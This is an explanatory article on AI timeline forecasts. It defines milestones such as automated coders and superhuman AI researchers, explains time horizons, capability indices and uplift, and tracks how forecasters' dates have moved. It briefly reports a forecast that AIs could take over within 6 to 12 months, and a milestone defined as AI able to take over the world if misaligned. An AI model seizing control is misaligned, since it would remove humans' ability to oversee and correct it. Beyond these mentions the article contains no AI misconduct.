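# Short, middle and long AI timelines: what each assumes and how each fits the evidence

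## What an AI timeline forecast states and how progress is measured

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasting groups, AI companies, survey teams and individual researchers publish them, with dates from 2027 to the second half of the century. The meaning of a "short" timeline has changed considerably. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that before ChatGPT it meant something like ten to twenty years, a point he credits to the policy researcher Helen Toner. Many people who defend long timelines today expect human-level AI within that span.

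A usable forecast includes a milestone, a probability distribution over when it might arrive, and the conditions those probabilities assume. "A 50% chance by the end of 2030 of AI that can do all white-collar work, if nobody deliberately slows development" has all three. "AGI by 2030" doesn't define AGI or give a probability or conditions, so people who interpret it differently can argue about it even when they expect the same things to happen.

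### The milestones

The nearest of the common milestones is the Automated Coder (AC), which comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines AC as an AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. An AI could meet this definition even if the engineers still did some things better, provided it was worth more to the company overall.

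The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone extends the test from coding to all of AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This requires both coding ability and research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments and ideas to pursue. A more advanced milestone in their forecast is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could therefore automate all white-collar work.

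High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the milestone in the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers. It is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This includes physical work, so if robots could fit pipes perfectly but cost more than plumbers, HLMI would not have been reached.

Difficulty rises roughly in that order, from AC through SAR and TED-AI to HLMI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed place in the order. Its most useful definition is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work, which is a lower bar than TED-AI, but the AI Futures Project uses "AGI" in its charts to mean TED-AI. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's definition as intellectual capabilities at or above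 those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Ord mentions a piece in *Nature* that set a much lower bar and argued that the frontier models of early 2026 already qualified as AGI. Under the first definition, AGI could come before or after SAR, because SAR requires outperforming all humans in one field, while AGI requires competence in nearly all fields.

The other steps are less settled than the list suggests. Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, noted in August 2026 that preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with "expert humans" on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. If that holds up outside such tasks, AC and SAR might arrive close together. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects the gap between SAR and TED-AI to be short, because a company with an SAR can use it to build better AI, while Halstead's forecast allows for several years. An AI could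 also reach TED-AI by outdoing top experts at everything done on a screen, yet fall short of HLMI because it couldn't do physical work such as laying bricks.

### Probabilities over dates

Forecasters usually publish a median date, the year by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The median fixes how much probability lies on either side of it and leaves open how far the later half stretches. An invented forecast for some milestone shows the difference this makes:

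| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Total chance by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 10% | 50% |
| 2031 to 2033 | 16% | 66% |
| 2034 to 2039 | 14% | 80% |
| 2040 to 2055 | 10% | 90% |
| After 2055, or never | 10% | 100% |

The median is 2030, and the mode, the most likely single year, is 2028. The 80% interval, which excludes the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to 2055. The chance of 2040 or later is 20%. These figures are consistent because the half of the probability that lies after 2030 can be spread over any number of years.

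If 2030 ends without the milestone and the forecaster has learned nothing else, the forecaster removes the first four rows and doubles the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%. The chance of 2040 or later becomes 40% and the median moves to 2037, even though the forecaster's underlying beliefs haven't changed. A missed median is therefore some evidence against a forecast, but not much on its own.

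Real forecasts can have this long tail. Daniel Kokotajlo is usually counted among the most prominent people with short timelines, yet Ord describes a forecast of his for TED-AI that peaked in 2028, had its median in 2030 and had an 80% interval reaching past 2050. Ord calls "four years" a hopeless summary of such a curve, since most listeners will take it to mean "three to five years".

Confusing the mode with the median has also caused trouble. In the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the scenario's authors explained that its dates were earlier than the authors' medians and close to most of their modes, which were around 2027 to 2028. A reader replied that writing a scenario by choosing the most likely next event at each step gives a date that is too early even for a mode. For example, suppose a scenario has three consecutive steps, and the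 length of each is drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of one year. The most likely length of each step is close to zero, so a scenario written this way would end almost immediately, even though the most likely total is two years and the average total is three.

It also matters whether a distribution is a model's output or the forecaster's considered view. Halstead's version of the AI Futures model gave AC a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought that was too confident, given what the model leaves out, so he published 60% and 80% as his own estimates for those dates.

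### Conditions

Many forecasts are conditional. The November 2026 update from Lifland and colleagues assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The group's August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. In the August post, the AI Futures Project conceded that it had earlier been unclear about this assumption. Its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some authors were explicitly assuming there would be none.

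Conditional and unconditional forecasts can differ widely. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2030 if nobody slows development, and 20% if governments or companies do. If she thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance, her overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. Her unconditional median is therefore later than her conditional median of 2030. Another forecaster who publishes only an unconditional 41% may hold the same views as she does.

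### Measures of progress

Most accounts place the milestones in the future, so forecasters track what they can measure now and try to work out which values would correspond to the milestones. Four measures are especially common.

**Time horizon.** METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has people complete a large suite of tasks and records how long they take. It then sets AI models to the same tasks and fits, for each model, a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In its simplest logistic form the curve is

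$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the task's length in skilled-human time, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the model succeeds half the time. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which $p$ reaches 0.8. With an invented $\beta$ of 1 it comes to exactly a quarter of $h$. A time horizon of eight hours therefore has nothing to do with how long the AI runs, and at the 50% level it is a long way from reliability.

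METR revised the chart on November 20, 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its newest evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about one human work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. The one-week figure comes without a success rate but is probably the 50% horizon, the one METR's chart is best known for. If so, and if $\beta$ were 1, a 40-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about 10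 hours at 80%, though the 10-hour figure is an illustration, not a measurement. Horizons on real work look considerably shorter, as Naam argues from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

The **Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)**, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Any single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. Epoch's statistical method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce the recorded results, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. The units are arbitrary, and only differences between scores are meaningful. The AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 in August 2026, rising by 15 points a year; at that pace it would have gained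 about four more points by late November. Companies keep their own versions, such as Anthropic's AECI, and these may not agree. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024.

**Effective compute** is training compute, the number of calculations used to make a model, multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company uses four times as much computing power as last year, and its new methods need only a third as much to reach a given level of ability, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Researchers estimate the gains from algorithms by asking how much computing power an older method would have needed to match a newer model. That comparison requires some measure of ability,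 so effective compute is not independent evidence alongside the ECI. The AI Futures model assumes that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points, and it expresses the current level of effective compute as that same 161. The group now shows the ECI by default on its website, partly because it now doubts that one number for training compute can determine what a model can do.

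**Uplift** is the factor by which AI help speeds up a worker or a kind of work, so 1x means no speedup. It is the most important measure for anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development, and the hardest to pin down. Kokotajlo's estimate for coding at AI companies in August 2026 was 2x, which is usable as a current value but is a judgement. An earlier METR study of developers found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task is no longer a good measure of uplift.

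Surveys give far higher figures. Answers to an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff averaged 4x. By October, employees using the company's most capable internal model reported about 12x, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence. A less direct question may work better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that research staff, asked what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, gave a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. If output were simply proportional to headcount, uplift would be 1/0.6, or about 1.7x. The same sort of trade defines AC, where the answer for software engineers would have to be 100%.

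The uplift AI gives a worker can be larger than the speed-up of the whole project. If AI makes coding four times faster and coding is half of a project, the project goes 1.6 times faster, or less if everyone is waiting for computing power. AI-attributable acceleration is the part of a rise in the overall pace of AI progress that comes from AI doing AI research. Lifland and colleagues derive a value of 1.7x from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and they stress that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

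Forecasting a milestone from any of these measures also requires guessing what level of the measure corresponds to it. The AI Futures forecasters say they do not know what time horizon would correspond to AC, or whether any finite one would, so they now rely on uplift. Kokotajlo's median guess is that AC corresponds to an uplift of 20x. Uplift is easier to interpret than time horizon but harder to measure.

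### The three clusters

Current forecasts fall roughly into three clusters by median date: short (2027 to 2030), middle (2029 to 2033) and long (2040 or later). The first two overlap in 2029 and 2030, so forecasts with medians in those years are classified by the mechanism they assume. A 2030 forecast belongs to the short cluster if the forecaster expects AI to speed up AI research sharply, and to the middle cluster if the forecaster extends steady trends and expects the steps after coding to be slower.

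No cluster covers 2034 to 2039, though a few medians fall there. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The gap doesn't mean that anyone thinks those years are unlikely. The invented forecast above has its median in 2030 and still gives them a 14% chance. A likely reason for the gap is that people who think present methods will suffice tend to forecast dates before the mid-2030s, while people who think something important is missing tend to add decades.

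The labels short, middle and long apply to forecasts rather than people, because someone can consistently hold a short forecast for SAR and a long one for HLMI, given how much physical work lies between them. The month of a forecast also matters, because forecasters can change their estimates within months. Lifland's median for SAR was around 2030 in August 2026 and had moved to 2027 by November.

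## Who forecasts what, and for which milestone

METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic on November 5, 2026, and several forecasters changed their dates within days. Most of the forecasts that people still quote predate the assessment, some by more than a year, and few are for the same milestone.

The newest forecasts are among the shortest. On November 10, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. He also relays a prediction by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, but that milestone is loss of control rather than a level of ability.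 In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours extrapolates Anthropic's internal data on research automation to near-full automation around the end of 2027, though his own median may be different.

Most of the later dates come from older sources. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports the median AGI forecast of nearly 2,000 people on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the results of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The survey's median was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday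 scenario has officially been postponed*, ruled out AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The programmer Andrej Karpathy's forecast comes only from a second-hand account on a personal blog, Twyman's *Daily AI Report from D.C.* According to Twyman, Karpathy expected in October 2025 that AGI would take another decade. Twyman adds that new coding agents had greatly impressed Karpathy by December, but gives no revised date.

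In the table, an asterisk marks a forecast from before November 5, 2026, and a dash means that the source reports no condition.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median or stated date | Condition | When stated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors | SAR | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Nov 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures authors | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Nov 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
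| Zvi Mowshowitz | SAR | Under 50% in 2027 | Slowdown would mean later dates | Nov 2026 | Zvi |
| Benjamin Todd | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | End of 2027 | Trend continues | Nov 2026 | Mowshowitz |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026 to 2027 | – | Jan 2025* | Forethought |
| OpenAI | AI researcher | March 2028 (target) | – | Before Nov 2026* | The Indian Express |
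| Gary Marcus | AGI | Not before Jan 2029 | – | Nov 2025* | Marcus |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI that learns any white-collar job as readily as a human | 2032 | – | By early 2026* | Forethought |
| Metaculus | AGI, including robotics | 2033 | – | Feb 2026* | 80,000 Hours |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | – | June 2026* | Astral Codex Ten |
| Andrej Karpathy | AGI | About 2035 | – | Oct 2025* | Twyman |
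| Toby Ord | AI that could take over and doubles the pace of science | 2038 | – | Early 2026* | Forethought |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | – | By early 2026* | Forethought |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | HLMI | 2047 | – | 2023* | 80,000 Hours |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | Automation of all occupations | 2116 | – | 2023* | AI Futures Project |

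Some of these dates are weaker evidence than others. OpenAI's March 2028 is a goal, and a company can set a goal that it expects to miss. Amodei's statement is nearly two years old, and a month after making it he allowed for dates up to 2030, though he was nearly certain that the milestone would come by then. Even people who take short timelines seriously doubted Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. An author at Redwood Research gave it about a 6% chance, before METR's report. Patel's 2032 is out of date, since he was among those who moved their forecasts to earlier dates in November.

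The conditions also matter more than they did a year ago. The Indian Express reports that Amodei has called for a voluntary global slowdown, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If the companies did slow down and SAR did not arrive in 2027, that would not necessarily mean the AI Futures forecast was wrong.

### How the forecasts have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have the best-documented record of revisions. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates for AGI (defined as TED-AI), going back to the earliest the project could find. The April 2026 dates below are approximate. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that both medians had moved a year and a half earlier, so each date is the previous median minus a year and a half.

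| When stated | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The early entries are rough. Lifland inferred Kokotajlo's 2070 median from a 30% chance by 2040. The November 2020 figure was for the "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and Lifland's 2060 was for transformative AI. Even so, Kokotajlo made his largest revision during 2020, when his median fell from about 2050 to 2030, and it has stayed between 2027 and 2030 in every entry since. Lifland's median fell later and in smaller steps, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in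 April 2025. Their medians were 31 years apart in 2021 and about four years apart in 2026.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts both moved later during 2025, but the press made the change look larger than it was. Several newspapers compared the old most likely year, 2027, with the new medians, and some attributed a model output that used Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. Marcus took the revision as confirmation that the scenario had never rested on sound analysis.

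The forecasts then reversed direction and moved earlier. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Their forecasts moved slightly earlier again in the August update. Kokotajlo then gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median for it was around 2030. By November both expected SAR in 2027, largely because of METR's report. Kokotajlo now expects SAR, the harder milestone, at least six months before the date he gave in April for AC.

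Other forecasters revised their timelines in a similar way. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks fifteen forecasts, including those of Kokotajlo, Amodei, Erdil, the Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis and the Metaculus community. It applies one milestone to all of them, the point at which machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans, although its author admits that this is a stretch for some forecasters. Most of the forecast dates moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Across 2025 several moved later, including those of Amodei, Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, and only Todd's moved earlier. Every forecast revised between January and April 2026 moved earlier.

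This pattern is a reason not to treat the fifteen forecasters as independent. They read the same model releases and one another's posts, so when they move together, they may be reacting to a single piece of evidence. FutureSearch's author adds that a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should make it now, because an up-to-date forecast already includes everything its author expects to learn. A long run of revisions in the same direction can therefore mean that forecasters were slow to react. Mowshowitz thinks many people should have made the November revisions months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own pace.

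Metaculus forecasters seem to have reacted less. In 2020, their median date for AGI was about 50 years away. That gap fell to around five years, but over the year to February 2026 the median date became two years later, reaching 2033. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog gives the median as February 2033 on September 4, 2026. This is a weak source, but if it's right, the Metaculus median barely moved while the named forecasters were moving their dates earlier. The question's definition of AGI may be part of the reason. 80,000 Hours notes that it requires general robotic abilities, so rapid progress in coding might not change the forecast much. It doesn't require long stretches of independent work or new scientific ideas, which makes the milestone easier to reach than TED-AI in that respect.

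### How much of the distance is a difference of milestone?

A single forecaster's dates for different milestones can show how much the choice of milestone affects a forecast. Kokotajlo has dated AC, SAR and TED-AI, and his forecasts from April and August 2026 are close enough in time to compare.

For AC, coding uplift has to rise from his August estimate of 2x to 20x, and he thought that the part above 1x doubled every five months, according to the AI Futures Project. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, so the time needed is

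$$5 \times \log_2 19 \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

Counting from August 2026, this gives about May 2028.

| Milestone | Kokotajlo's approximate median | When stated |
|---|---|---|
| AC | May 2028 | August 2026 |
| SAR | End of 2028 | August 2026 |
| TED-AI | Mid-2029 | April 2026 |

The whole sequence takes a little over a year, and would probably be slightly shorter if the TED-AI date were also from August. Lifland's April medians were three years apart, at mid-2030 for AC and mid-2033 for TED-AI, because he expected slower progress after AC. This makes it hard to separate differences in milestone from disagreements about mechanism. One can't convert everyone's TED-AI forecast into an AC forecast by subtracting a fixed number of years, because the short and middle clusters disagree about the length of that gap.

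The AI Futures date for SAR is 2027, and Erdil's date for the full automation of remote work, a milestone close to TED-AI, is 2045. Going from SAR to TED-AI takes about half a year on Kokotajlo's earlier dates, and three years is a generous allowance on Lifland's. The difference in milestone therefore explains roughly 3% to 17% of the 18-year gap. Some of the rest may come from the age of Erdil's forecast, but most is probably real disagreement.

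Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies part of that disagreement. People who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But Lifland and Erdil disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards HLMI, so two people could agree on every test result for the next three years and still have timelines that differ by decades.

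The milestone matters much more when comparing the short and middle clusters. The AI Futures date for SAR and the Metaculus date for AGI are six years apart. The same allowance of half a year to three years explains up to half of that gap, before adding anything for robotics. The Metaculus figure also predates METR's report, and Lifland's SAR median moved by about three years between August and November. Differences in the milestone and in the month of the forecast could explain the entire six years.

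Forecasts that include physical work or actual adoption are even harder to compare. In the AI Impacts survey, changing the question from all tasks to all occupations moved the median by 69 years, though an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. Scott Alexander's views are more coherent and show a similar effect. His median for AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, and he gives even odds that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years later. Adding the two gives roughly 2044, although medians don't add exactly. His date for ability falls just after the middle cluster and his date for use falls in the long one, though both reflect the same beliefs about the technology. Waiting for adoption accounts for about ten of the 17 years between the AI Futures date for SAR and his date for widespread use.

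Differences in milestone probably explain less than a fifth of the gap between the short and long clusters when both forecasts are about what AI can do on a computer. They can explain more than half when the long forecast is about adoption.

### Broad timelines

In his early 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord challenges sorting people into short- and long-timeline camps. He argues that most people should instead have a broad distribution that takes both possibilities seriously.

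One of Ord's reasons is that well-informed forecasters from different fields have disagreed widely for years. Anyone who holds a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that some equally capable people see the matter more clearly, but Ord thinks that happens about half the time. His other reason is that the forecasters' own distributions are broad. He divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for TED-AI by US presidential term: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but the three curves in Forethought's essay have the same general shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlap a lot. Ord thinks averaging them is a reasonable approach. His own 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

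If Ord is right, some of the people who argue publicly about timelines have much the same probability distribution in mind and are describing different parts of it. Ord agrees both with the person who stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, because that would matter enormously, and with the person who says that ten to twenty years is more likely.

Ord is mainly interested in planning. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the leading companies and the US president will probably be the ones in place today. By 2035, a financial bust could have removed some of those companies, and China could have built up its own chip industry. Some useful projects are also slow. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, and gives transformative AI only about a 20% chance of arriving in that time. Mowshowitz, whose dates are much earlier, agrees that plans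 need a fallback. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

Ord's picture of overlapping curves fits somewhat less well after the November revisions. He gave transformative AI about a 20% chance within five years, while the AI Futures authors now give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance within about fourteen months. The milestones differ and Ord may have changed his mind since, but these two forecasts overlap much less than the ones he was comparing. His argument from disagreement is also somewhat weaker whenever new evidence leads people who used to disagree to revise their forecasts in the same direction, as METR's report did for at least some of them. It is still a good argument against near-certainty, which the AI Futures authors don't claim either.

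The clusters are still useful, because a broad distribution is often an average over different accounts of how AI progress works. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two such accounts. In one, AI speeds up AI research, and some milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. In the other, current systems lack an essential ability, and the chance is 5%. Her overall probability is 32.5%. If 2028 ends without the milestone, the weight on the first account should fall from 50% to about 30%:

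$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

A second forecaster could also start at 32.5% by believing in a single account of steady progress. After the same uneventful 2028, he would keep that account and move his dates slightly later, while the first forecaster would now put most of her weight on a missing ability and might add decades to hers. Both had published the same probability for 2028, so nobody could have predicted this difference without knowing which accounts they had in mind. Readers who know the accounts can also start comparing them with the evidence before the end of 2028, because the accounts imply different things about how quickly AI research is going now and which tasks AI still fails at.

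## The case for 2027 to 2030: AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters in the short cluster expect a feedback loop in which AI does more and more of the work of building better AI, and each improvement makes the next one come sooner. In AXRP's podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that in the *AI 2027* scenario, this loop takes a fictional company from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, in about a year. Lifland recalls that Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, expected this so early because he felt that AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly had to train them for those.

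The argument has four premises:

1. AI is close to doing all the coding that AI research requires.
2. Research taste follows soon after coding, so AI can also choose which experiments to run.
3. Faster research shortens the wait for the next improvement, and this effect grows as AI gets better.
4. No other input, such as computing power or data, runs out first.

The premise about coding is the best measured. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Part of the rise may be because researchers chose different tasks to delegate. In a poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. But the agents succeeded on only 25% of the tasks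 that involved writing code for inference systems, the software that runs finished models.

How close coding is to being automated also depends heavily on the kind of coding. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's suite, the 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies. AI research needs both kinds of coding, but by these estimates the same models' horizons are 40 to 60 times longer on the first kind than on the second.

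The evidence on research taste is thinner. OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea they identified behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea only started working well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named, Infobae reports. The forecasters mostly use judgement to estimate how fast taste improves. The AI Futures Project has a scale for how fast it improves with effective compute. Lifland raised his median on that scale from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing preliminary results from P-Zero Research, while Kokotajlo stayed at 3.

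A commenter on Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, gives an estimate that shows why the third premise matters so much. The commenter, who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely, guesses that unassisted humans might need about five years to get from an AI that fully automates research engineering to one that automates all of AI research. If AI help made that work five times faster on average, it would take about one year. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence that AI already speeds up progress, but it is an assumption that the speed-up will keep growing instead of shrinking as the easy ideas run out.

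Outsiders can barely check the fourth premise. METR reported no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz notes with regret that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Among the forecasters, Lifland thinks a shortage of good training data would probably push dates back a little, and Halstead suspects that AI research includes unknown steps that can't be sped up.

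### The August 2026 uplift model

The simplest way the AI Futures forecasters turn this argument into a date is a model with three parameters. It starts from coding uplift, subtracts 1 so that only the part contributed by AI remains, and assumes that this part grows exponentially until it reaches the level that corresponds to AC. If $U_0$ is uplift now, $U_{AC}$ is uplift at AC and $d$ is the doubling time, the wait is

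$$T = d \times \log_2\left(\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_0-1}\right)$$

With Kokotajlo's medians, that comes to about 4.25 doublings of five months each, or 21 months. Uplift would rise from 2x in August 2026 to 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November, 17x in April 2028 and 20x in May 2028.

None of the three values is a direct measurement. The 2x is a compromise between METR's study of developers, the survey of Anthropic's staff and researcher Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for all AI research labour. The full AI Futures Model gives 32x, which the forecasters lowered to 20x because the model does not account for the possibility that AIs complete some coding tasks less efficiently than humans.

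The doubling time comes from two surveys of Anthropic employees. They estimated uplift at 1.25x for a model released in September 2025 and at 4x for one that went into internal use seven months or less before the second survey's results appeared. The part above 1 therefore grew twelvefold, which would mean a doubling time of about two months. The second model, Claude Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. If employees always exaggerate the part above 1 by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. But the surveys differed, since the earlier figure is a median among people selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

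Changing the values one at a time shows which of them matter:

| Values | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 8 months | 4.2 | 34 | June 2029 |
| AC at 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |
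| AC at 100x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4x now, 3.5 months, AC at 20x | 2.7 | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.2x now, 8 months, AC at 32x | 7.3 | 58 | June 2031 |

The threshold for AC affects the forecast least, though it sounds like the most speculative assumption. Assuming that AC needs five times as much uplift as Kokotajlo thinks makes the forecast only a year later. The doubling time matters more because the wait is proportional to it, and the evidence for it is two surveys at one company. Reasonable combinations of these assumptions give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2031, which covers most of the short and middle clusters.

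Kokotajlo's published median for AC was earlier than the simple model's date. In the full model, the doubling time shortens as AI automates a larger share of coding tasks, and he moved the result forward by another month because events had been following *AI 2027* at about 75% of its pace. The published August forecasts, as given by Lifland and colleagues, were:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% by | 90% by |
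|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people using the same model had median dates more than two years apart, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo's median dates for AC and SAR were about a year apart, roughly twice the gap that the simple model's date for AC suggests.

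### Time horizons, revenue and the agreement between methods

The forecasters had two other ways to estimate how capable an AI must be to count as an AC.

For the older one, they extrapolate METR's time horizon and guess which horizon would correspond to AC. The result depends heavily on that guess. The AI Futures Project reported that in April Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he requires from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, that change makes AC about six months earlier. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and the answer can shift the date by much more.

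The other method uses revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so the forecasters extend that relationship and guess what its revenue would be when AC arrives. Using ECI instead of calendar time lets the method reflect a slowdown in data-centre construction or a speed-up from automated research. It leaves out other reasons for revenue to rise, such as a company devoting more of its computing power to customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected slower growth and assumed five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, a revenue guess that is ten times too low makes the predicted date about 15 months too early.

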